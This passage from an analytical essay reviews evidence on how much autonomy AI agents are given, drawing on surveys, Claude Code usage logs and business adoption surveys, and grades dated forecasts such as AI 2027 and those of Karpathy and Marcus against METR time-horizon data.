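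Most of these agents take few steps on their own. Of 60 systems with data on this, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. The first figure would have a margin of error of about 12 points if the sample were random, but Pan and colleagues recruited through events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and through their professional networks.

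One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but can't change their order. Sixteen of the 20 teams set up their agents similarly. Another team gives its agent read-only access to investigate faults in live systems, so the agent can write a bug report but an engineer has to make the repair. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox and with automatic tests before any change reaches the live system.

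The teams set these limits themselves, largely because models make mistakes. Reliability was their biggest problem, and 74% of the systems with evaluation data relied on people to check the agent's output. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams may deliberately keep humans involved however models develop.

That suggestion is hard to assess from data this old. The teams were using models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which could handle only much shorter tasks than the best models of autumn 2026. If unreliable models caused the ten-step limit, a repeat of the survey should show much longer runs once teams have had time to rebuild their agents around newer models. Runs should stay about the same length if the cause is that people prefer to stay involved. Rebuilding also takes work. When a newer model broke an agent that had been running well, some teams kept the old model in service alongside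 it.

### What agent products allow

Products on the market permit well over ten steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and rated each on the five levels of autonomy that Feng had helped define, from the user as operator (level 1) to the user as observer (level 5).

Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, because they act once and then wait for the next message. Browser agents reach levels 4 and 5. After sending a request to Perplexity's Comet, the user can't easily steer it until it finishes. Business agents are rated at level 1 or 2 while a person sets up their triggers and rules, but the finished agent can run at levels 3 to 5, starting work whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which work with customer records, require approval by default, but those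 that start automatically can run in the background without it.

These ratings are compatible with the ten-step figure because the two studies measured different things. Staufer and colleagues used public documents to rate the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily configure. Pan and colleagues asked what teams had built. A product can allow level 5 while most of its customers use it at level 3, much like the deployment overhang that Anthropic describes.

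The index also records what companies advertise. Twelve of the 30 products emphasise research and summarising information, 11 automate business processes such as sales or staff support, and seven fill in forms, place orders or make bookings. The index excludes agents that can only write code, so these counts show the range of products, not how much people use each type. Twenty of the 30 support MCP, though several companies promote their own connectors ahead of it.

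### Four hundred thousand coding sessions

Logs are better evidence of use than product documents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts and assigned each session to one main activity.

About 56% of sessions involved writing, fixing or testing code, or managing other agents that did so. Another 17% involved operating software, such as deploying a program, and 14% involved planning or working out how an existing system behaves. The remaining 13% produced data analysis or prose.

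The mix of uses changed quickly. In seven months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and data analysis and writing together rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance site, and the average rose by 27%. That estimate is coarse and better for comparing months than for pricing the work.

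Anthropic sorted the decisions in each session into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change and which commands to run). People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Most of these users therefore largely set the goals themselves and let the agent choose how to reach them.

Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, close to the limit on steps that most teams in Pan and colleagues' survey had set. Occasional runs exceeded 100 actions. A "step" in the survey might cover several of Claude's actions, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an ordinary coding session is less exceptional than the day-long runs that companies publicise.

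The agent did more when the user knew the subject. A prompt from someone the classifier rated a novice led to about five actions, and a prompt from an expert led to twelve. The classifier rated people's knowledge of the task, not their job, so an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Along with weak models and cautious settings, this helps explain why agents' typical runs are short, since many users can't yet specify a job well enough to let the agent work for long.

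The report leaves out non-interactive sessions, in which a program starts Claude Code and nobody monitors it as it runs. Anthropic says these sessions account for a substantial share of activity. Agents are also likely to have the most autonomy in them, so the 70% figure may overstate how much of the planning people do across all use.

### Browser agents and the weight of software

Browser agents leave fewer public records. The main usage figures come from a study of Comet between July and October 2025, which Stein compares with data from other services. The comparison shows how much the apparent dominance of software depends on which services are measured.

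| Source of data | Period | What it counts | Share in computing and mathematical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public MCP servers | November 2024 to February 2026 | Downloads | 92.0% |
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models | May to November 2025 | Text processed | 58.0% |
| Claude API | November 2025 | Use by other companies' software | 51.7% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Chatbot conversations | 36.0% |
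| Comet | July to October 2025 | Requests to a browser agent | 30.4% |
| World workforce | 2023 to 2024 | Workers | 1.8% |

The Comet row is the only one that covers just a consumer agent. OpenRouter's figure includes ordinary chat, and by late 2025 tool calls made up only about 15% of the text OpenRouter processed. The Comet data are rough because the categories in Stein's table add up to only about 84% after a conversion between two job classifications.

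Still, the gap between 92% and 30% is too large for such errors to explain. Developers install MCP servers, whereas anybody can type a request into a browser. People used Comet mainly for productivity and learning, and more in knowledge-intensive jobs than in others. These users had also adopted Comet in its first few months, and the study ended almost a year before Muse and Dots appeared. People might well use Muse less for software work and more for bookings.

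Office and administrative work made up 15.1% of Claude API use, the second-largest share of any group. That is about three times its share of the world's workforce, so companies use AI heavily in office work as well as in software.

### Why business surveys disagree

Estimates of how many companies use agents vary widely across surveys of managers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, August 2026) reports the consulting firm McKinsey's May and June survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Deloitte (August 2026) found in its own survey that only 15% of organisations had reached coordinated use of agents at scale.

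| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one business function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,035 people at smaller companies | The same | 22% |
| Deloitte | 501 US leaders whose organisations were at least piloting agents | Coordinated agents across many functions | 15% |

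Different thresholds explain most of the gap. A company with one agent that answers IT questions from staff throughout the firm can answer yes to McKinsey's question, but it would need several agents that pass work to one another across departments to reach Deloitte's top category.

The two surveys also have different denominators, which has the opposite effect. Deloitte excluded organisations that weren't yet trying agents, whereas McKinsey's percentages include them. In McKinsey's data, 57% of large companies were at least piloting agents, so the 40% that were scaling them make up about 70% of that group. In Deloitte's survey, 43% were expanding agents across functions and 15% had reached coordinated use, or 58% in total. On a similar basis, the two surveys' results are roughly the same, even though their headline figures are 40% and 15%.

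Survey results also depend on who answers. All of Deloitte's respondents worked on their organisation's agent strategy, and over half led technology departments. They may know more about the agents than an average manager, but they also have a stake in reporting progress. Both firms sell advice on adopting AI.

Neither survey measures how much work agents do. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents roughly quadrupled in two months, but a company with that kind of growth would give McKinsey the same answer before and after. Use can therefore grow very fast among existing users while the share of companies using agents rises slowly. That seems to be partly what happened among large companies, where the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share not using them at all fell only from 30% to 27%.

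Tinkoff and colleagues find that companies use agents most often in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, but no more than 12% of respondents report using them in any one function. Technology companies use them in software engineering far more than other companies do. Retailers use them most often in marketing and sales, and advanced manufacturers in supply chains and production. Deloitte's respondents were scaling agents mainly in customer service, IT and engineering, where tasks are repetitive and mistakes are less serious.

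Although use is growing, only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attribute any operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. By contrast, 80% say AI makes them personally more productive. The profit question covers all AI, including chatbots, so it doesn't measure whether agents pay for themselves. One respondent in five says running costs have limited their organisation's use of AI.

### The case for slow diffusion

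Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, offer an explanation for slow progress in companies. They argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology" whose large effects will arrive slowly and which people and organisations will continue to control.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides based on the essay, distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion, stages that people tend to treat as one. Its argument about speed depends on this distinction. In his programming example, language models are the invention, and the innovation is a product, an AI code editor. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to create simple apps, and continues as people adapt what they do to the technology. A better model is progress in invention, but innovation and diffusion can still take years.

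Between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of companies scaling agents rose by 13 points among large companies and by one point, to 22%, among smaller ones. Over the same period, the longest tasks that models could complete grew several times over, and companies of any size could buy the same models. Something other than the models' ability must account for the difference, perhaps money, or staff who know how to connect an agent to old systems.

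Deloitte's interviews suggest that unprepared business processes are among the obstacles. Only about a fifth of its respondents considered theirs ready for agents. Most organisations were adding agents to existing procedures, because redesign takes years and managers want a return within months. "Today, we cannot do redesign. It is too expensive," said a systems architect at a healthcare company.

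An opponent can answer that agents may require less redesign than earlier technologies did, because an agent that can use a screen can work with a company's existing software. The figures for smaller companies also miss employees who use agents on their own initiative. Muse spread quickly without any company reorganising. A rise from 27% to 40% in a year is quick for large companies, even if it is slow compared with the pace at which models improve.

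*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay published on LessWrong, accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about how fast AI will spread. It agrees that benchmarks can mislead, that reliability lags behind capability, and that adoption is slow where mistakes endanger people. But it argues that they understate how much AI will eventually change. The two positions are compatible, since a technology can spread slowly and still transform nearly everything.

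### Whether people will keep control

In their second premise, which concerns control, Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, according to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The teams Pan and colleagues studied fit that description closely, because they could have let their agents run longer but chose a fixed sequence with a person at the end. Claude Code's users also fit it, since they make most of the planning decisions.

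But people may not keep control just because they can. Companies gain when an agent interrupts less, and experienced users of coding agents already approve fewer actions one by one. Stein adds that general-purpose tools are harder to oversee. A company can ban a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, or require a signature for it, but somebody has to judge each action taken with a general-purpose tool in its context. Reviewing every action becomes more tiresome as these tools' share of use grows, and people would then exercise less of the control they formally have.

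Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is still a choice, which laws, insurance and liability can influence. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up from September 2025, rejects the idea that a technology's own logic determines its effects on society. Its examples are AI companions, whose popularity surprised most observers, and election manipulation, which was widely predicted but has not materialised. This is a fair reason not to predict the future of agents from a chart of time horizons. It is an equally good reason to doubt confident predictions of slow adoption, since the pace of adoption is also hard to foresee if the effects are.

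### Whether other work will follow software

The opposing view is that software is the first field to change and others will follow. Anthropic makes a cautious version of this claim, writing that Claude Code "may be a preview" of knowledge work in general. The premise is that programmers adopted agents first because they had the tools and the inclination, and that their work is not much better suited to agents than other knowledge work.

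People in other occupations use Claude Code almost as successfully as software workers do. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of software workers. But these figures cover only sessions that produced code. If a lawyer has Claude write a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts, the script's success is little evidence of whether an agent could negotiate a contract. Narayanan could still count the script as diffusion, because it resembles his own example of individuals starting to make simple apps.

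The doubling of data analysis and writing is better evidence, because the product of that work usually isn't software. But the users had already chosen a coding tool, and some of the increase may come from programmers using it for their reports.

Software's lead looks smaller in company surveys than in the logs. About two in ten respondents to Tinkoff and colleagues' survey say their organisation is scaling coding agents, and about the same proportion say it is scaling AI agents in general. Other agents have nearly caught up in the number of companies using them, but coding agents probably still do far more work, since developers account for so much of the traffic.

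The main objection to treating software as a preview of other fields comes from Pan and colleagues, who found that coding agents are a rare case in which a compiler or a set of tests can quickly detect mistakes. The agent that prepares insurance approvals has no such check. Its developers learn of an error when a patient's approval is late or somebody loses money, and by then the agent may have repeated the mistake many times. If fast checks explain software's lead, other fields will follow only as far as people can build fast checks for them.

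Anthropic's own study had a version of this problem. Its strictest measure of success requires hard evidence, such as a passing test, a saved code change or the user's explicit confirmation. When a session ends with a written report, there is no test to run, so Anthropic can't tell from the logs whether the report was good unless the user says so.

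## Forecasts of agent autonomy and how they have fared

Forecasters who expect agents to change quickly and those who expect slow change have both made predictions with dates, some of which have passed. A forecaster can be right about what models can do but wrong about what companies let them do alone or how many people use them, so the table separates these subjects.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of rapid progress. Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving software. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised language models for years. Gartner advises companies on technology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records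 of predicting events.

| Subject | Forecaster and date | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI automates coding, then AI research | 2027 | Open; slower than predicted in 2025, faster in 2026 |
| Capability | Anthropic, 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Very unlikely |
| Capability | Marcus and Ernest Davis, May 2025 | AI will not do most of the messiest tasks of over an hour reasonably well within 12 months | May 2026 | Right |
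| Capability | Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee are about a decade away | About 2035 | Open |
| Capability | OpenAI, October 2025 | An AI research "intern", then an automated AI researcher | September 2026, then March 2028 | OpenAI says it has the first; the second is open |
| Capability | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2026 | AI handles most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Not yet |
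| Capability | Forecasting Research Institute panel, published 2026 | An 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours (experts) or 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | Too low |
| Capability | Anthropic, June 2026 | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds | 2027 | Open; on track in tests |
| Capability | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms human AI researchers | 2027 | Open |
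| Permitted autonomy | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Personal agents ask before buying | 2025 | Right, and still true |
| Permitted autonomy | Gartner, June 2025 | Agents make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions alone | 2028 | Open |
| Adoption | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Personal agents struggle to find many users | 2025 | Right |
| Adoption | Gartner, June 2025 | Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects | End of 2027 | Open |

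### The reasoning behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* presents a dated scenario with numbers that readers can check later. In it, agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research, which produces better coding agents that speed it up further.

The forecast depends heavily on whether each generation of agents speeds up research more than the last one did. Suppose three equal steps of progress would take three years at the old pace of AI research. If agents raise the pace to two, then three, then four times the original, the steps take six, four and three months, for a total of 13 months. If the pace stays at double, the same progress takes 18 months.

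This loop runs inside AI companies. An agent that designs experiments at OpenAI needs computing power and a sandbox, but none of a shopping agent's permissions. *AI 2027* could be right about AI research even if personal agents still ask users before every purchase.

People took the scenario seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander claims that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right in a 2021 post about the next five years. He concedes exceptions, such as the date of American limits on chip exports to China and a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

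### How the scenario did in 2025

*AI 2027* described personal assistants in mid-2025 that could order food or add up a spreadsheet, but would check with users before buying anything and struggle to become widely used. Meanwhile, coding and research agents would begin to change the professions they worked in. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) considers this uneven success the part of the forecast that held up best. Browser agents from Perplexity and OpenAI struggled to gain users, while coding agents improved enormously.

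Observer concludes that agents succeed inside products people already trust. Its evidence is Sparky, an assistant in Walmart's app. About half of the app's users have tried Sparky, and its users place orders 35% larger than other customers do. But people who spend more may be more likely to try Sparky. Five months later, Meta's Muse attracted millions of downloads as a separate app, though Meta's name and advertising presumably helped.

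The scenario's quantitative predictions were less accurate. AI Futures Project calculates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months, and what the scenario predicts for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

One of the lowest grades went to the forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because *AI 2027* came out before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The speed-up it had estimated for early 2025 had arrived by about the end of that year. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, an author says the low grade came mostly from this revised starting point, and much less from slow growth afterwards.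 The reply also says that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. Customers were paying more than forecast for models that were less capable than forecast.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that other forecasters also overestimated AI's progress on benchmarks in 2025, though its author doesn't think the group should change its views much in response. Some individual predictions missed by far more. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a rating of "mostly false" to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. It also records that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AI would match his skill at proving theorems by the end of that year, which it didn't.

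Epoch AI also points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about what follows from them. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and the start-up Mechanize disagree about how much a benchmark reveals about real work, so higher scores won't resolve their disagreement.

### From 2027 to 2030 and back

After slow progress in 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates back. Its December 2025 model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Kokotajlo's own estimate was around 2030. He added that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario in April 2025, so missing the 2027 date would not refute what the team believed then.

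AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The team's next update shortened the timelines slightly.

The largest change came in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the team as saying that all its forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A researcher has to do more than write code, so the team now expects a harder milestone to arrive before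 the date Kokotajlo gave in the spring for an easier one.

The biggest reason was METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). Anthropic shared the test scores of every model it had built, including three that were better than any the public had seen. Around October 2025, the scores began to rise about twice as fast.

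METR's best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, on abilities that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, which implies that progress would be about 1.2 times the old pace without it. In August, Anthropic had said that its models had not reached the point of making two years of progress in one, which is the same pace as METR's central estimate.

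Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's own staff hadn't expected a substantial speed-up either.

This evidence is weaker than the change in dates suggests. The bottom of METR's range is the top of Greenblatt's, so his forecast may prove nearly right. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause, while the economists Imas and Garicano emphasise spending. Most of METR's reasoning is redacted, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

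The scenario also looks less accurate on task length. Naam notes that it had agents completing software tasks several months long by now, and more than a year long by the end of 2027. METR's best figure is about one work week, at 50% success. If that figure doubles every four months, it will pass two months of work in late 2027, at least a year behind the scenario.

The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models, but it campaigns for a pause in frontier development, and a forecast of superhuman AI researchers next year makes a pause sound more urgent.

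### Predictions by Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025 Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but criticized its imprecise wording and lack of intermediate predictions. With weeks to go, even 6% looks high. In METR's November tests, no model designed an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful, which is a much easier task than prize-winning research.

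Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2026 that the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing most software engineering from start to finish. That same month Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Observer. Anthropic's own figure for May was over 80%. Even 100% would not fulfil Amodei's prediction, because engineers also decide what to build, diagnose failures and take responsibility for the result. In October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour internal tasks without help. Anthropic's agents may do better, but people still led most of its research and development in August.

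Anthropic made a more modest prediction in June 2026, writing that AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027 if the trend in task length held. This assumes that METR's time horizon keeps doubling roughly every four months. Faisal reports that the best models have already reached about a week, so one more doubling would bring them to two weeks early in 2027. The prediction will probably come true on METR's tests. It is much less certain that a customer could hand over a project of several weeks and get back usable work, since the agents that spent six days on research questions wrote papers that experts rejected.

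OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher is a target rather than a forecast. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it an "internal goal" in October 2025 and added that the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). OpenAI also had an earlier target, an AI research "intern" by September 2026, and announced on 6 September that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. OpenAI set and marked this test itself, and human direction makes it much easier to pass.

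The internal success rates that OpenAI has published imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, doubling every five months. At that rate, it would reach about 24 hours, or three working days, by March 2028. An automated researcher would need to run projects that last for months, so OpenAI needs either faster growth or a way to split a large project into pieces that agents can finish and check.

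Anthropic and OpenAI both profit when people expect rapid progress. Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, and OpenAI has been trying to raise money at a much higher valuation. That is a reason to discount their forecasts, although their internal data gives them better evidence than most outsiders have. In September, both also called for slower development, which a company interested only in its share price would be unlikely to do.

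### Karpathy's decade of agents

Companies were calling 2025 the year of agents, but that October Karpathy, who was running an education start-up, said it would be the decade of agents. He judged agents by whether a company could employ one like an intern, and thought they fell short because they didn't remember what they were told from one day to the next, weren't good enough at using a computer, and often misunderstood code that differed from common examples. He expected researchers to solve these problems in about ten years.

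Karpathy had watched self-driving cars give convincing demonstrations and then need years of further work. In what he calls the "march of nines", each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

How quickly agents become reliable depends on how long each additional nine of reliability takes. In Ord's model, where an agent has a constant chance of failure, one more nine means a failure rate ten times lower, and so tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. METR's recent trend, in which task length grows roughly tenfold a year, would add about one nine a year. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI now succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes. To complete a 40-hour job 99% of the time, they would need a failure rate about 3,300 times lower, or about three and a half more nines.

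That would take three and a half years at METR's pace. On OpenAI's internal work, the implied 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, and at that pace it would take more than 20 years. Karpathy's forecast of a decade falls between the two. Neither pace is reliable over such long periods, but the calculation shows that his forecast is compatible with METR's chart.

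### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who spent years leading AI research at Meta, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that learning to predict text doesn't teach them how the world works, so they can't reliably predict what an action will cause and plan accordingly. He co-founded a start-up, AMI Labs, to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

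He has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate, because each new word has some chance of taking the answer off course. That argument is weaker for agents, which can notice some mistakes and try again. The argument about planning is harder to dismiss, because some actions, such as sending a payment, can't be undone, and an agent has to foresee their results. Less foresight is needed for writing software, since an agent can run a bad program, see it fail and fix it.

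LeCun's general claim has no date, so it can't fail. In 2022 he made a more specific claim, that even a much larger language model would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object on it. Current language models easily answer questions about this.

### Marcus on reliability

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected a testable prediction, then circulating on social media, that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks of more than an hour. They also objected to METR measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

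Their prediction was right. In June 2026, a month after its deadline, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In July, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about 16% of freelance projects. Their criticism of the chart has held up less well, because the trend continued for another 18 months and through two changes of tasks.

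After METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success rate behind that estimate is a low bar for reliability. He noted that METR had no data at 95% or 99%, and that a real engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. He also thought much of the recent improvement came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and automatic checks, rather than from larger models.

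METR's 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR also reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon of about two hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell which tasks were in the first third could rely on GPT-5 completely for those.

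If Marcus is right about the source of the gains, it makes little difference to products at first, because users benefit equally from a better model or a better harness. It matters more for forecasts, because a trend that depends on adding tools could slow once developers have added the obvious ones. Marcus too has an interest in the debate, since he writes books and a newsletter on the shortcomings of AI.

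### Cancelled projects and decisions made alone

Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate control of risks. In the same announcement, it predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by themselves in 2028, compared with none in 2024. Gartner, which sells advice on telling good projects from bad ones, expects the market to grow even though many projects will be bad.

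It is too early to judge Gartner's forecast that 40% of agent projects will be cancelled. According to McKinsey's survey, large companies are expanding their use of agents, but a company can expand one trial while cancelling two others. Even if Gartner is right, the cancellations will be weak evidence about the limits of agents, because a company that starts ten cheap trials and keeps six may be choosing sensibly.

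The 15% forecast may be impossible to score, because there is no agreed way to count decisions. A programmer using Claude Code lets it make most decisions about which files to change and which commands to run. Some software teams passed 15% long ago if those decisions count, but most companies are probably far below it if the count includes only decisions that a manager would recognise.

Few other forecasters have made precise predictions about when agents would ask permission. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that personal agents would ask before making purchases, and Dots and Duet still do so at the end of 2026. Coding agents have moved away from asking, and Claude Code no longer requests approval by default. A forecast of "agent autonomy" that doesn't specify the kind of agent could therefore be right about one kind and wrong about another.

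### Forecasts that were too low

On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. According to Naam, METR's chart already showed 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May. The difference is smaller than METR's measurement error, so on that figure alone the panel was nearly right.

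But models kept improving after May. METR's November update gives no new 80% figure, and Naam estimates about nine hours for OpenAI's models from their scores on other benchmarks. If he is right, the panel's forecast was five to six months behind, assuming one doubling every four months. Experts and superforecasters missed by almost the same amount, so the error doesn't seem to come from a lack of technical knowledge or forecasting experience.

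Some people expected growth in time horizons to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, projected a return by the end of the year to the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The latest reported pace is one doubling every 3.6 months. No slowdown was visible in November, though one could still come in 2027.

The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. With a year left, whether the first prediction still holds depends on what counts as "particularly scary", since OpenAI has had to warn more than 100 organisations about its own agents. The second already looks doubtful if METR is even roughly right about Anthropic, though "meaningfully" is open to interpretation.

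Forecasters mostly expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026. The AI Futures Project made both errors. It lengthened its timelines after slow progress in 2025, just before progress sped up, and has now shortened them again after a fast 2026. Its latest update may be correct, but this record is a reason to give the most recent year's results less weight than the project does.

### From 40 hours to 320

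If the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and METR's trend continues with a doubling every four months, the horizon will reach 80 hours after four months, 160 after eight and 320 after a year. At 40 hours a week, 320 hours is eight weeks of a person's work.

The result depends a good deal on the doubling time. METR's January revision gives several, according to which models are included.

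| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | METR, all models since 2019 | 145 hours |
| 130.8 days | METR, models since 2023 | 277 hours |
| 4 months | The assumption above | 320 hours |
| 3.6 months | Latest reported pace | 403 hours |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 687 hours |

The starting figure of 40 hours is also uncertain. If it is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the four-month trend gives between about 140 and 740 hours.

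All these figures assume that growth continues at a steady rate. METR says it has seen no slowdown that would justify fitting a curve that levels off. It adds that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so no one can tell from the data where a ceiling would be. A deliberate slowdown would also break the trend, and OpenAI paused training twice in 2026.

The agent would still fail half the time on 320-hour tasks. The tasks it could complete 80% of the time would be about 103 hours long in Ord's model, but only 23 hours long if the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon matched Claude Opus 4.6's. Since 23 hours is less than a working week, a customer who wants an 80% success rate might still be unable to hand over a week's job.

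The next assumption is that ability on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists the differences between the two that METR itself acknowledges. Software has to be able to score every task, which excludes much work that calls for judgment. No task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. By contrast, an agent arranging a conference would have to share a budget and negotiate with a hotel's agent, and it would lose the deposit if it booked the wrong week.

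METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. It also times people who are new to a project, so a 320-hour task on its scale might take a specialist as little as 32 hours. Extrapolating OpenAI's internal figures for a year at the growth rate they show gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

An agent that could do eight weeks of ordinary work would still need its developer and user to let it run that long, and outside institutions to accept what it did. These decisions don't follow a doubling time. A company might make them all in one product launch, as Anthropic did when it changed Claude Code's default, or refuse to make them for years because of one expensive accident.

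Finally, a longer horizon helps only with long jobs. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Most of what people ask of a personal agent also consists of short, separate tasks. A year of booking tables, paying bills and moving meetings might add up to 320 hours, but it is made up of hundreds of errands. For those, the user needs an agent that almost never gets a ten-minute job wrong.
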